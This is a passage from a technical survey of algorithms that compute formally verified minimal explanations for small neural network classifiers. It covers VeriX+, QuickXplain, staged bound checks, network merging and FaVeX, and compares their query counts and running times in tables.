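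Wu and colleagues also gave a digit network cropped greyscale photographs and traffic signs, which it could only classify as digits. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger reason than a randomly chosen digit about 93 percent of the time, and a traffic sign about 98 percent of the time. The network's confidence alone separated these images from digits less well. However, photographs and digits are easy to tell apart, and each reason took around 40 seconds to compute, so the result is more useful as evidence of what a reason's size measures than as a practical detector. They say they did not aim to compete with specialised methods.

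Training also strongly affects the size of reasons. Wu and colleagues trained a second digit network on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered by an adversarial attack. For correctly classified digits, the average size of a reason fell from 177 to 128 pixels. These averages understate the change because they exclude images for which the empty set is sufficient, which made up 4 percent of the sample for the ordinary network and 52 percent for the adversarially trained one. Counting those images as having reasons of size zero gives averages of about 170 and 61 pixels.

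### Freeing a group with one query

The order changes how many pixels remain in the reason, but the plain loop still needs one query per pixel. VeriX+ saves queries by trying to free many neighbouring features in the order at once. It starts with all the features as one group and handles each group as follows:

1. Split the group into a first half and a second half, without changing the order.
2. Query whether the whole first half can be free together with everything freed so far.
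3. If Marabou proves it, free the first half and query the second half. If that succeeds as well, free it and finish the group. If it fails, apply the procedure to the second half, or keep it if it is a single feature.
4. If the query on the first half fails, apply the procedure to the first half, or keep it if it is a single feature. Then apply the procedure to the second half.

If step 4 leaves a second half with only one feature, a single query decides it.

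If only the last of eight features has to stay, the procedure frees features 1 to 4, fails to free 5 to 8 together, frees 5 and 6, fails on 7 and 8, frees 7, and fails on 8. This takes six queries instead of eight.

If the solver decides every query, group testing returns the same set as the one-by-one loop does for the same order. A proof that a whole group can be free also holds when only some of its features are free, so the loop would have freed every member too. A group that contains a feature the loop would keep always fails the test, and the procedure then narrows the search until it finds that feature.

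The number of queries therefore depends only on how many features stay and where they are in the order. For an image with 1,024 pixels, the procedure gives these counts:

| Pixels that stay | One by one | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,024 | 2 |
| one, last in the order | 1,024 | 20 |
| 256, all at the end of the order | 1,024 | 387 |
| 256, every fourth pixel in the order | 1,024 | 1,279 |
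| all | 1,024 | 1,535 |

Testing pixels in groups saves a large share of the queries when few pixels are kept. When many are kept, it can take up to 50% more queries than the plain loop, because it first tries large groups that are certain to fail. The two rows with 256 kept pixels show why the order matters for speed as well as size. A good order puts the removable pixels first, so a single proof can free hundreds of them, while a poor order scatters the kept pixels so that almost every group contains one.

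De Palma and colleagues found that group testing was slower than testing pixels one by one on CNN-7, where about 457 of a digit's 784 pixels stayed in the reason. It took 9,165 seconds on average, against 7,980. FaVeX therefore goes back to testing features one at a time after the first single feature fails.

### The most likely competitor first

For a ten-class network, each query requires up to nine solver checks, one for each class that might outscore the predicted one. A proof requires all nine, but a failed query can stop at the first class for which Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time. VeriX checked the classes in no particular order. VeriX+ sorts them by their scores on the original input, so for a 4 that looks like a 9, it checks class 9 first. If only one class can outscore the predicted one, a good ranking reduces the average number of checks needed to reach it from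 five to one.

This confidence ranking leaves the reason unchanged and saves time only on failed queries, so it should help most where many pixels stay. The measured times roughly agree. The ranking cut the time by 9 percent on the convolutional digit network, where 106 of 784 pixels stayed, and by 36 percent on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where 665 of 1,024 stayed. Group testing mainly reduces the number of proofs, each of which takes nine solver questions, so the two techniques complement each other.

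The next table gives average times in seconds as Wu and colleagues added techniques one by one. The radius was 5 percent for MNIST and 1 percent for the other datasets. "FC" is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs, and "CNN" is the small convolutional design with a layer of 20 ReLUs.

| Network | VeriX | + confidence ranking | + groups | + order from bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
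| MNIST, FC | 92.3 | 81.4 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| MNIST, CNN | 439.2 | 398.9 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| GTSRB, FC | 614.9 | 488.0 | 233.8 | 149.7 |
| GTSRB, CNN | 1,897.6 | 1,312.7 | 394.0 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10, FC | 438.0 | 357.7 | 292.2 | 238.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 1,617.0 | 1,033.5 | 448.2 | 371.1 |

VeriX+ cut the time on the convolutional MNIST network from 439.2 to 42.0 seconds, the reported 90 percent reduction, and most of that came from group testing. The smallest saving, 45 percent, was on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, where even the better order left 466 pixels in the explanation. VeriX+ computes explanations much faster for these networks, but they are all tiny. Marabou still has to answer every query exactly, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale to large contemporary models.

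### QuickXplain: trying the other half

VeriX+ can also use a version of QuickXplain, the older algorithm that Huang and Marques-Silva had adapted but not run. Like group testing, QuickXplain splits the group and queries the first half. If that query fails, group testing searches inside the first half, while QuickXplain first queries the whole second half. If Marabou proves that the second half can be free, QuickXplain frees it and then returns to the first half. If neither half can be free as a whole, it works through the first half and then the second.

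QuickXplain therefore changes the order as it runs, and it can return a different reason. It can free a large block that group testing might have to keep, because group testing would first free scattered features elsewhere, which reduces the margin. But QuickXplain usually needs more queries. For 1,024 features, it takes 11 queries if all of them can be freed and 2,046 if all of them have to stay, compared with 2 and 1,535 for group testing.

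How much QuickXplain helps depends on the starting order. On the convolutional GTSRB network with the VeriX order, it reduced the average reason from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels. With the order from bounds, it reduced the average only from 355.8 to 355.3 pixels and took 330 seconds instead of 251. QuickXplain can partly make up for a poor order, but group testing with the order from bounds seems the better choice in these experiments.

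Wu and colleagues also removed a redundant test from the version by Huang and Marques-Silva. When a half consists of a single feature and its query has just failed, VeriX+ keeps the feature without testing it again. This saved about a quarter to a third of the queries on each of the six networks, with the same feature order and the same explanation sizes. On the fully connected MNIST network, for example, the average number of queries fell from 577 to 437.

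### Which work can run in parallel

VeriX+ computes its one-pixel bounds in parallel, since none of them depends on another. The deletion loop's queries cannot run that way, because features that pass separate tests may not be free together. A third input added to the running example shows how this happens. Take

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 0.75 + ReLU(x₁ + x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

at the input (0, 0, 0), with ε = 1. If only x₁ is free, the two ReLU terms are equal and cancel, so g stays at 0.75. If only x₃ is free, the last term is zero and g is never below 0.75. Each of them passes its own test. But with both free, x₁ = 1 and x₃ = −1 give 0.75 + 0 − 1 = −0.25, and the prediction changes. Freeing x₃ removed the protection that ReLU(x₁ + x₃) gave against changes in x₁.

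A loop returns {x₂, x₃} if it tests x₁ first and {x₁, x₂} if it tests x₃ first. Both sets are minimal, and the two proofs cannot be merged into a proof for {x₂}.

The results of failed tests, however, can be combined. If only x₂ is free, x₂ = 1 gives g = −0.25, and that counterexample remains an allowed input when more features are freed. So x₂ belongs in every sufficient reason. Parallel tests of single features can therefore prove that a feature must stay fixed, but a feature that passes its test may still be needed once others are freed.

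The example also shows that a bound too loose to prove anything can still be useful for sorting features. With one feature free at a time, IBP's lower bounds on the margin are −0.25 for x₁, −0.25 for x₂ and 0.75 for x₃. The bound for x₁ is far below the true minimum of 0.75, so a verifier relying on it would return "unknown". The three bounds still rank x₃ first, and an exact solver then finds a minimal reason.

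Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, developed other parallel techniques alongside a method called Dichotomic search. According to Wu and colleagues, this method uses binary search to find a transition feature, the next one in the order that cannot be free, and then restarts from the beginning to look for another. Several processors can share the search for a single transition feature. One processor needs about ten rounds of halving to find it among 1,024 features. Seven processors could test seven evenly spaced cut points at once, narrow the range to an eighth in each round, and finish in four rounds.

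Dichotomic search has to start a new search for almost every feature it keeps. In the runs by Wu and colleagues, it needed between 6.5 and 8.6 queries per kept pixel. On the fully connected MNIST network, it took 1,203 queries and 82 seconds, while VeriX+ with QuickXplain took 437 queries and 36 seconds. Their reasons were close in size, averaging 176 and 168 pixels respectively. On the convolutional GTSRB network, dichotomic search took 4,040 queries and VeriX+ took 559. Part of this much wider gap came from the feature order, because dichotomic search used the older VeriX-style ranking and kept 479 pixels, while VeriX+ kept 275.

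Counting queries also puts a method meant to run in parallel at a disadvantage, since extra queries don't necessarily take extra time. VeriX+ still runs its queries one after another, and Wu and colleagues suggest adopting the parallel techniques of Izza and colleagues in future.

### Bounding the smallest reason from both sides

Bassan and Katz (2022) had already designed an algorithm around the difference between failed tests and proofs in *Towards Formal XAI*. Its two threads can run in parallel. One runs a deletion loop, and the size of its current set is an upper bound on the size of the smallest reason. The other looks for small sets of features that can change the class by themselves and uses them to compute a lower bound on that size.

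A single feature that can change the class, such as x₂ in the example, must be in every sufficient reason. If two features can change the class only together, like x₁ and x₃, every sufficient reason must contain at least one of them. The lower bound is

number of such single features + smallest number of features that includes one from every such pair.

In the example, the lower bound is 1 + 1 = 2. The loop also returns two features, so its reason is the smallest possible, and showing this doesn't require searching all candidate sets. In general the two bounds differ, but their ratio limits how much larger the reason can be than the smallest one. If the loop returns seven features and the lower bound is five, the reason is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest.

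Choosing the fewest features that cover all the pairs is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is also computationally hard. Bassan and Katz used a greedy method whose answer can be up to twice the minimum, so it has to be halved to give a safe lower bound. Their paper does not mention halving it, so the guaranteed ratios could be somewhat worse than the reported ones.

The lower-bound thread also saves the deletion loop some queries. The loop can skip features that must stay, and once it frees one member of a pair, it can keep the other without a query. Bassan and Katz added two more shortcuts. One is an earlier form of binary search, which runs once for each kept feature and continues from where the last search stopped. The other reuses counterexamples. After finding one, the algorithm fixes the freed features at their counterexample values and checks which of the remaining features can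 then change the class on their own. These checks are fast because almost every input is fixed, and they prove that any feature that changes the class has to stay.

Bassan and Katz tested this with Marabou on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format. The networks had hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. Freed pixels could take any value, with no radius limiting them. The tests used the 100 images from each dataset on which the network was least confident. On MNIST, after one hour per image, the new algorithm had decided 40.4 percent more pixels than the plain loop with the same order, and its explanations were 9.7 percent smaller. Switching the shortcuts off one at a time showed that reusing counterexamples did the most to increase the number of decided pixels, and binary search did the most to shrink the explanations.

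The average ratio to the lower bound was 1.61 on MNIST and about 1.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Only 16 percent of the MNIST runs finished within the hour, so for most digits the ratio was measured while the loop was still shrinking the set. The experiments ran on a single processor core, and Bassan and Katz report no speed-up from parallel execution.

### Bundles

Bassan and Katz also replaced single pixels with bundles, which are groups of related pixels that an image segmentation method chooses before the search starts. The loop frees or keeps each bundle as a whole. The pixels in the kept bundles still form a sufficient reason, but minimality applies only to bundles, so a kept bundle may contain many pixels that could have been freed. Bundles are never split, whereas VeriX+ splits a failed group into smaller groups until the search reaches single pixels.

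| Images | Features | Finished in an hour | Average time (seconds) | Ratio to lower bound on smallest pixel reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixels | 16% | 3,264.5 | 1.61 |
| MNIST | bundles | 100% | 115.3 | 5.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 100% | 140.8 | 1.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | bundles | 100% | 119.6 | 1.62 |

On images of digits, bundles cut the average time by a factor of 28, and every run finished. On images of clothing, bundles saved little time because the pixel version already finished in about two minutes. Bassan and Katz judged the bundle explanations easier to understand after looking at examples, but did not test this with users.

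The ratio of 5.13 means that a digit's bundle explanation could be about five times as large as the smallest sufficient set of pixels. The ratio may be high partly because the lower bound is weak. If changing a whole bundle can change the class, that proves only that every sufficient reason contains at least one of its pixels, however many pixels the bundle contains.

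## 2025 to early 2026: cheap bounds answer first, and costlier checks follow

VeriX+ sent every query to an exact solver, including those that bounds alone could have settled. Three projects from 2025 and early 2026 avoid some of this work by running a fast check on each query first, then a slower one only if the query is still undecided.

### Three stages and the answers they can give

Boumazouza, Ducoffe and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks*, a set of slides on work at Airbus, arrange three kinds of check by running time. For each feature that the loop tries to free:

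1. An adversarial attack searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the feature stays in the reason.
2. Otherwise, bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the loop frees the feature.
3. Otherwise, a complete verifier decides.

In the first two stages, an attack settles a query only if it finds a counterexample, and a bound settles it only if the bound is positive. The complete verifier can settle a query either way, but if it runs out of time, the feature stays in the explanation.

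No query has both a proof and a counterexample, so the faster stages can never give a different answer from the exact one. If the traversal order is the same and the exact stage always finishes, the staged loop returns the same set as an exact solver alone, and only the running time changes. *FAME*, the same team's March 2026 paper, also keeps an exact solver as an optional last stage, because bounds alone cannot show that a reason is minimal.

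The order of the first two stages also affects only the running time. Boumazouza and colleagues note in *FAME* that bounds become looser as the allowed region grows, while counterexamples become easier to find. Bounds should therefore settle most queries early in the loop, and attacks should work better towards the end. Some complete verifiers already work in stages internally. The branch-and-bound procedure that De Palma and colleagues describe looks for a counterexample, then computes bounds, and splits the query only if both fail.

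The Airbus slides include a test on MNIST digits that shows what each stage does. In the last column, bound propagation first frees a group of pixels with a single call, and attacks run on many pixels at once.

| | Exact solver only | Three stages | Three stages and groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels settled by attacks | 0 | 58 | 61 |
| Pixels settled by bounds | 0 | 583 | 303 + 286 as a group |
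| Pixels settled by the exact solver | 784 | 143 | 134 |
| Average size of the reason | 111.85 | 111.85 | 110.93 |
| Time per explanation (seconds) | 3,877 | 1,783 | 496 |

The slides label the first three rows as numbers of calls, but these rows add up to 784 in each column, so they appear to count the pixels that each stage settled. If so, the bounds settled about 87 percent of the removable pixels, while the attacks found counterexamples for only about half of the pixels that had to stay. The average size is the same in the first two columns, as it should be.

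The three stages cut the exact solver's share of the work by 82 percent but the running time by only 54 percent. The queries that reach the exact solver are probably harder than average, because the earlier stages settle the easy ones. Adding groups saved another 1,288 seconds, although the exact solver settled only nine fewer pixels. Most of that saving must have come from elsewhere, but the slides do not break the time down by stage.

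### The fatigue model at Airbus

The slides also include a case from industry, in which the network is a surrogate, a fast substitute for a slower engineering calculation. It takes 216 loads and predicts 81 stress values, which engineers use to measure fatigue at particular locations. There is no predicted class to preserve. The property given in the slides is "local stability", which presumably means that the outputs must stay close to their original values.

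With the exact solver alone, an explanation took 18 minutes and 48 seconds, used 216 exact calls and kept 107 inputs on average. With stages and groups, it took 2.14 seconds, used 4 exact calls and kept 36 inputs. In that configuration, one call to bound propagation freed an average of 176 of the 216 inputs. Attacks then settled 34 inputs, bounds settled 2 and the exact solver settled 4.

That is a speed-up of more than 500 times, but the figure is self-reported and appears under the heading "preliminary results". The slides omit the network's size, the radius, the hardware and the number of inputs explained. *FAME* develops the group step further, but its main experiments are on images and do not include the fatigue model.

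The drop in size needs a separate explanation, because staging alone leaves the reason unchanged. The order of testing may have caused it, since freeing 176 inputs as a group is equivalent to testing those inputs first, and a different order can lead to a different minimal reason. Alternatively, the exact solver may have run out of time on some baseline queries, leaving some removable inputs among the 107. The cause is not given in the slides. The slides also include a run with stages but without groups, in which attacks settled 104 inputs but the average reason had 72. If every successful attack keeps an input, the reason cannot have fewer than 104, so at least one of these figures must be measuring something else.

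The digit results are easier to interpret. They show a smaller speed-up, about eight times, with almost no change in size.

### Interval bounds before each MILP call

In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues add a bounds stage to the MILP method of 2019. They use no attacks and, as in 2019, no radius. For each feature, the loop does the following:

1. Run IBP with the kept features fixed and the others free. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, free the feature without calling the solver.
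2. If not, use the new intervals to simplify the MILP constraints.
3. Let the MILP solver decide, then restore the original constraints before testing the next feature.

Their example network has two inputs, with x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the two class scores are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. At the input (0.7, 0.2) the scores are 1.4 and 0.4. When x₂ is free, IBP gives the ranges [1.1, 1.7] and [0.4, 1.0]. Since 1.1 is greater than 1.0, x₂ is removable and no solver call is needed.

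This proof succeeds by only 0.1 because it bounds the two scores separately. Subtracting the scores first gives a margin of 2h₂. Since h₂ is at least 0.2, the same intervals prove a margin of at least 0.4. Bounding the margin directly would therefore leave fewer queries for the solver.

When x₁ is free instead, the margin falls to zero at x₁ = 0, so no bound can prove the query and the solver has to run. The intervals still help by tightening the upper and lower limits that the MILP encoding contains for every neuron, which Gomes and colleagues compute once for the whole input domain. Fixing x₂ at 0.2 lowers the upper limit of h₁ from 1.2 to 0.9, which gives the solver a smaller range to search. If a ReLU is always on or always off within the intervals, the encoding no longer needs a binary switch for it.

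Gomes and colleagues tested 14 small networks on five datasets: Iris (4 features), Wine (13), Sonar (60), Digits (64) and MNIST (784). The networks had 3 to 8 layers with 3 to 16 neurons each. Both methods return the same reasons, so the tests compare only their running times. The next table gives total times for some of the networks.

| Dataset | Inputs explained | Layers × neurons per layer | MILP only (seconds) | IBP first (seconds) |
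|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 15 | 6 × 6 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Wine | 18 | 6 × 8 | 4.77 | 5.72 |
| Sonar | 21 | 3 × 4 | 6.09 | 13.20 |
| Sonar | 21 | 8 × 12 | 160.78 | 58.52 |
| Digits | 180 | 3 × 8 | 186.55 | 189.13 |
| Digits | 180 | 6 × 12 | 3,505.43 | 375.80 |
| MNIST | 20 | 4 × 8 | 1,455.59 | 2,443.89 |
| MNIST | 20 | 4 × 10 | 5,267.60 | 2,899.72 |
| MNIST | 20 | 6 × 8 | 9,170.63 | 2,513.24 |

The best result is the 89 percent saving on the largest Digits network. But the new method was faster on only six of the 14 networks. The eight on which it was slower were mainly smaller networks, where the solver was already fast.

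On MNIST, running IBP before the MILP solver slowed down queries on the first network but sped them up on the other two. Explaining 20 images takes 15,680 queries. With IBP first, the average query took between 0.16 and 0.18 seconds on all three networks. With the MILP solver alone, it took 0.09 seconds on the first network, 0.34 on the second and 0.58 on the third.

Overhead accounts for almost all of the time that remains with Gomes and colleagues' method, although they describe it as minimal. On the largest MNIST network, they report a total of 2,513 seconds, of which the solver used 0.13. Interval arithmetic on a network with a few dozen neurons takes very little computation, so the rest probably went into rewriting the constraints for each query. A more efficient implementation might make the method worthwhile on smaller networks too.

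The solver times are hard to interpret. IBP can never show that a feature has to stay, so every kept feature requires at least one solver call. But 0.13 seconds for 20 images is 6.5 milliseconds per image, enough for very few calls. Either the reasons contained very few features or the measurement left out some of the solver's work. The total times are a safer basis for comparison.

The paper does not report what share of the solver calls IBP avoided, but that share cannot exceed the share of features that the loop frees, which averaged less than 40 percent in the 2019 experiments. If the reasons here were of similar size, most queries still needed the solver, and much of the benefit came from the simpler constraints. IBP narrowed the limits of at least 93 percent of the neurons in those queries. It also allowed 32 to 68 percent of the binary switches to be removed, depending on the network,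 compared with 0 to 23 percent without it.

### A smaller network first

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) apply the staged approach to the network itself in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. They first run a query on a much smaller version of the network and restore the missing neurons only if the query stays undecided.

To build the smaller network, their method computes an interval for every hidden neuron over the region the query allows. It then selects neurons that behave alike in that region, such as sigmoid neurons (whose outputs lie between 0 and 1) that all stay close to 1. It merges them by removing them and adding the range of their possible contributions to the next layer. The smaller network therefore outputs a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score.

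A third hidden unit in the two-input example shows the effect:

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.75 + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Free x₁ within [−1, 1] and fix x₂ at 0, so that each unit's output lies in [0, 1]. If intervals replace all three units, the lower limit on the margin is 0.75 + 0 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.45, and the query is undecided. If an interval replaces only the last unit, the margin lies in

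0.75 + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + [−0.2, 0].

The two remaining units cancel, so an exact verifier finds a lower limit of 0.55. This proves x₁ removable without using the full network.

A reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, because the original network's scores always lie inside the smaller network's ranges. If the whole range of the predicted class is above the ranges of all the others, the original network must predict that class. A minimal reason for the smaller network may not be minimal for the original, because the ranges also contain scores that the original network never produces. With all three units replaced, neither input can be freed, so {x₁, x₂} is a minimal reason for the smallest network, although x₂ alone is sufficient for the original.

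The method removes this slack by refinement:

1. Build a network with 10 percent of the original neurons and query whether the next feature can be free. If the verifier proves it, free the feature.
2. If not, take a counterexample from the smaller network and run the original network on it. If the class changes there too, keep the feature.
3. If the original network's class stays the same, the counterexample comes only from the merging. Restore another 10 percent of the neurons and query again, up to the full network.

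For the next feature, the method starts from the network size it has reached, since later queries cover larger regions and are harder to prove. Each refined network merges only neurons that the previous one merged, so its ranges lie within those of the earlier networks and every earlier proof still holds.

Bassan and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with the same minimal reason as the plain loop on the original network, assuming that every query on the full network ends in either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Their experiments use CORA, a verifier that propagates sets of values through the layers. According to the appendix, exact output sets are often infeasible to compute, so the method encloses them in larger sets. A query can therefore stay undecided even on the full network. The reasons found in the experiments are sufficient, but the proof does not guarantee that they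 are minimal.

The experiments used a radius of 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The first two time columns below give the average time for a complete run. The sizes are averages from runs that stopped at a time limit.

| Images | Original network (seconds) | With merging (seconds) | Time limit (seconds) | Size, original network | Size, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 207.8 | 122.0 | 100 | 408.7 | 204.4 |
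| CIFAR-10 | 1,838.2 | 1,180.5 | 1,000 | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502.4 | 230.6 |

Merging saved 41 percent of the time on MNIST, 36 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on GTSRB. It also produced smaller reasons because the faster method tests more pixels before the time limit. In theory, both methods reach the same reason if they are allowed to finish.

The time saved depends on how much faster a query runs on a smaller network. On GTSRB, an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10 percent of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90 percent. On MNIST, the times were 0.08 and 0.25 seconds, a much smaller difference.

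Bassan and colleagues also tested whether refinement was necessary by fixing the network size in advance. On MNIST, the best fixed size was 50 percent of the neurons, which left 285.5 pixels at the time limit. With 10 percent, the ranges were too loose and 507.3 pixels remained, while with 90 percent the queries were slower and 372.7 remained. Refinement left 204.4, clearly better than any fixed size. On CIFAR-10, refinement left 308.2 pixels, barely fewer than the 310.6 left by a fixed network with 90 percent of the neurons.

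They argue that merging helps more in larger models with more nonlinear units. A result on a language network with few such units supports this, since merging cut the time only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds. But on three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, merging saved 29, 25 and 29 percent of the time, so the benefit did not grow with size. The activation function may also matter. With a 20-second limit, on an MNIST network that used ReLUs instead of sigmoids, merging reduced the average explanation size only from 439.7 to 380.4 pixels.

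The traversal order and the radius still strongly affect the result. In a separate MNIST test, the sensitivity order from VeriX gave reasons averaging 153 pixels. An order based on Shapley values, a common attribution method, gave 176, and testing the pixels in image order gave 231. Raising the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average size from 59 to 219 pixels and doubled the time.

Bassan and colleagues also compared their method with VeriX on the network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline. Their method took 36 seconds per explanation, while the VeriX paper reported 8,815 seconds for this architecture. Merging cannot account for most of that gap, because it saved at most 56 percent on the image classifiers. VeriX used the exact solver Marabou, whereas CORA can stop after computing an enclosure.

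## December 2025: branch and bound under a time limit

Staging saves time on easy queries, but hard ones still need a verifier that can split them into cases. The methods described so far mostly restart that verifier for each query, which repeats a lot of work because successive queries in a deletion loop often differ in only one or two free features. FaVeX, the tool with the margin-based order, carries results over from one query to the next. De Palma and colleagues described it in a December 2025 preprint and published the work at ECOOP 2026, a programming languages conference.

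### The verifier and its time limit

FaVeX uses OVAL, an existing branch-and-bound framework, with bounds from α-β-CROWN. This method combines the optimised slopes of α-CROWN with the multipliers that β-CROWN uses for split conditions. Each query goes through these steps:

1. Run a short attack of ten gradient steps from one random allowed input. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves the query.
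3. Otherwise, split on the ReLU that seems to affect the tightness of the bound most, and bound both cases. Keep splitting the undecided cases, processing up to 2,000 at a time on a graphics processor, and run longer attacks of 500 steps along the way.
4. If the time limit passes first, return "unknown".

The verifier computes the limits l and u of the hidden neurons only once per query, before the first split. Recomputing them for every case could tighten the bounds, but each case would take longer.

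De Palma and colleagues limited each query to 60 or 300 seconds, depending on the benchmark, and used the 60-second limit when comparing definitions on the two convolutional networks. This limit makes the verifier incomplete in practice.

On the smallest networks, they found it faster not to split. For FC-10x2, and for FC-50x2 on MNIST, they send queries that the bounds leave undecided straight to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, much as in the staged loops. On the harder networks, Gurobi solves only the cases with no unstable ReLUs left, which are ordinary linear programs.

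### Groups until the first single failure

FaVeX first checks whether all features can be free at once. If the verifier cannot prove this, FaVeX halves the groups as VeriX+ does, with two changes.

First, a query about a group gets a tenth of the full time limit, or 6 seconds when a single feature gets 60. An "unknown" answer about a group does little harm, because the algorithm then tests smaller parts of the group and keeps a feature only after querying it alone at the full limit. De Palma and colleagues chose the factor of ten because it worked well in their experiments.

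The other change is that FaVeX stops testing features in groups after the first failed query on a single feature, and tests the rest one by one. With a good order, most of the removable features come before that point, and later groups are likely to contain at least one feature that has to stay.

The number of queries for an image with 1,024 pixels follows from these rules, assuming that the verifier settles every query:

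| Pixels that stay | One by one | VeriX+ groups | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,024 | 2 | 1 |
| one, last in the order | 1,024 | 20 | 21 |
| one, first in the order | 1,024 | 29 | 1,034 |
| 256, all at the end of the order | 1,024 | 387 | 268 |
| 256, every fourth pixel in the order | 1,024 | 1,279 | 1,033 |
| all | 1,024 | 1,535 | 1,034 |

FaVeX never needs many more queries than the plain loop, but in return it depends more on the order of the pixels. If the first pixel is necessary, FaVeX tests all the others one at a time, even when testing them in groups would have freed them in a few steps.

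### Starting from the cases of the previous search

FaVeX reuses the list of cases from one branch-and-bound search in the next query. De Palma and colleagues show this on a small network trained on breast cancer data, with nine input features. To decide whether features 1 to 5 and 8 can be free together, the verifier splits on one ReLU and then splits the "off" case on another. It ends with three cases: the first ReLU is on, the first is off and the second is on, or both are off. The next query also frees feature 9. FaVeX starts this query from the three cases instead of the whole region, so it doesn't have to find the two splits again.

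This is sound because the saved cases still cover every possible input, however large the region has become. FaVeX saves the cases the verifier has proved and those still undecided when the search stopped. It reuses only the splits and has to bound every case again, because a larger region can add inputs to a case. In the two-input example with the margin 0.75 + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the case "first ReLU off, other ReLU on" is impossible while x₂ stays at 0. Once x₂ is free, the same case contains the input (−0.1, 1), where the margin is −0.15 and the class changes.

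A search that ends with n cases has first gone through n − 1 undecided ones. Skipping those saves about half of the bound computations if the old splits still suit the new query. If they don't, the verifier starts with many cases when a few might have been enough. De Palma and colleagues therefore discard the saved cases when there are more than k of them, with k tuned on separate images. They also discard them after a timeout on a single feature, since the saved cases would probably make the next query time out too. After a timeout on a group, FaVeX goes back to the cases from the call before the one that timed out.

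The idea comes from IVAN, a tool that reuses searches when a developer slightly modifies a network. In FaVeX the network stays the same and the set of free features changes.

A verifier can also reuse proofs instead of splits. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, record combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has shown to contain no counterexample. The verifier can skip these combinations in a later query, but only if the later region lies inside the earlier one. The deletion loop mostly enlarges the region, because it frees features, and the (−0.1, 1) example shows how an old proof can then fail. Group testing suits this reuse better, because each half of a failed group gives a region inside the one the verifier has just searched. Elsaleh and colleagues added their method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks, including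 finding minimal sufficient reasons. The largest speed-up they report across the three is 1.9 times.

### Changing only the newly freed features

The verifier needs a counterexample for every feature that has to stay in the explanation, and without one it may search until the time limit. FaVeX therefore adds a second attack between the short attack and branch and bound. It takes the end point z of the previous attack, the input that came closest to changing the class, and fixes the previously free features at their values in z, so only the newly freed features vary. For a single new feature, this reduces a search over hundreds of dimensions to a search along one line. FaVeX runs 128 attacks along this line in parallel, starting from both ends of the allowed range and from random points in between.

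An example with a linear margin shows why this can work so well. Suppose the margin is 1 at the input, and the loop has freed three features that can lower it by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the previous attack found the worst case, the margin at z is 0.1. If a new feature can lower the margin by 0.9, setting it to one end of its range changes the class immediately. An attack from a random point would have to move all four features in the right directions.

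The restricted search can also miss counterexamples. One example is the three-input margin from the discussion of parallel tests, 0.75 + ReLU(x₁ + x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₂ fixed at 0. While only x₁ is free, the margin is 0.75 everywhere, so it gives the attack no basis for choosing x₁. If z has x₁ = −0.5, no value of x₃ changes the class, although x₁ = 1 and x₃ = −1 together would. After a miss, the query goes to the full verifier, so the miss only adds running time.

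### Speed on the fully connected networks

De Palma and colleagues compared FaVeX with a plain one-by-one loop, modelled on VeriX, and with binary search, modelled on the group testing of VeriX+. They ran all methods with OVAL instead of Marabou and used the same order for each dataset, so the differences come only from how each method handles the queries. Each run used one GPU and six CPU cores.

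The next table gives average times in seconds over the first 100 test images. The last three columns add the accelerations cumulatively, so the FaVeX column includes the switch to single features. "Kept" is the share of the image's pixels that are in the reason.

| Network and images | ε | Kept | One by one | Binary search | + reused cases | + restricted attack | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
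| FC-10x2, MNIST | 0.1 | 9% | 182.62 | 65.21 | – | 25.98 | **21.21** |
| FC-10x2, GTSRB | 0.05 | 34% | 518.34 | 345.48 | – | 56.26 | **26.08** |
| FC-50x2, MNIST | 0.2 | 11% | 243.38 | 146.45 | – | 58.33 | **48.16** |
| FC-50x2, GTSRB | 0.1 | 28% | 688.24 | 476.55 | 275.47 | 55.40 | **30.48** |
| FC-50x2, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 20% | 468.23 | 197.55 | 110.91 | 25.13 | **13.92** |

FaVeX was 3 to 16 times as fast as binary search and 5 to 34 times as fast as the plain loop. The dashes mark networks where Gurobi solves the hard queries, so there are no saved cases to reuse.

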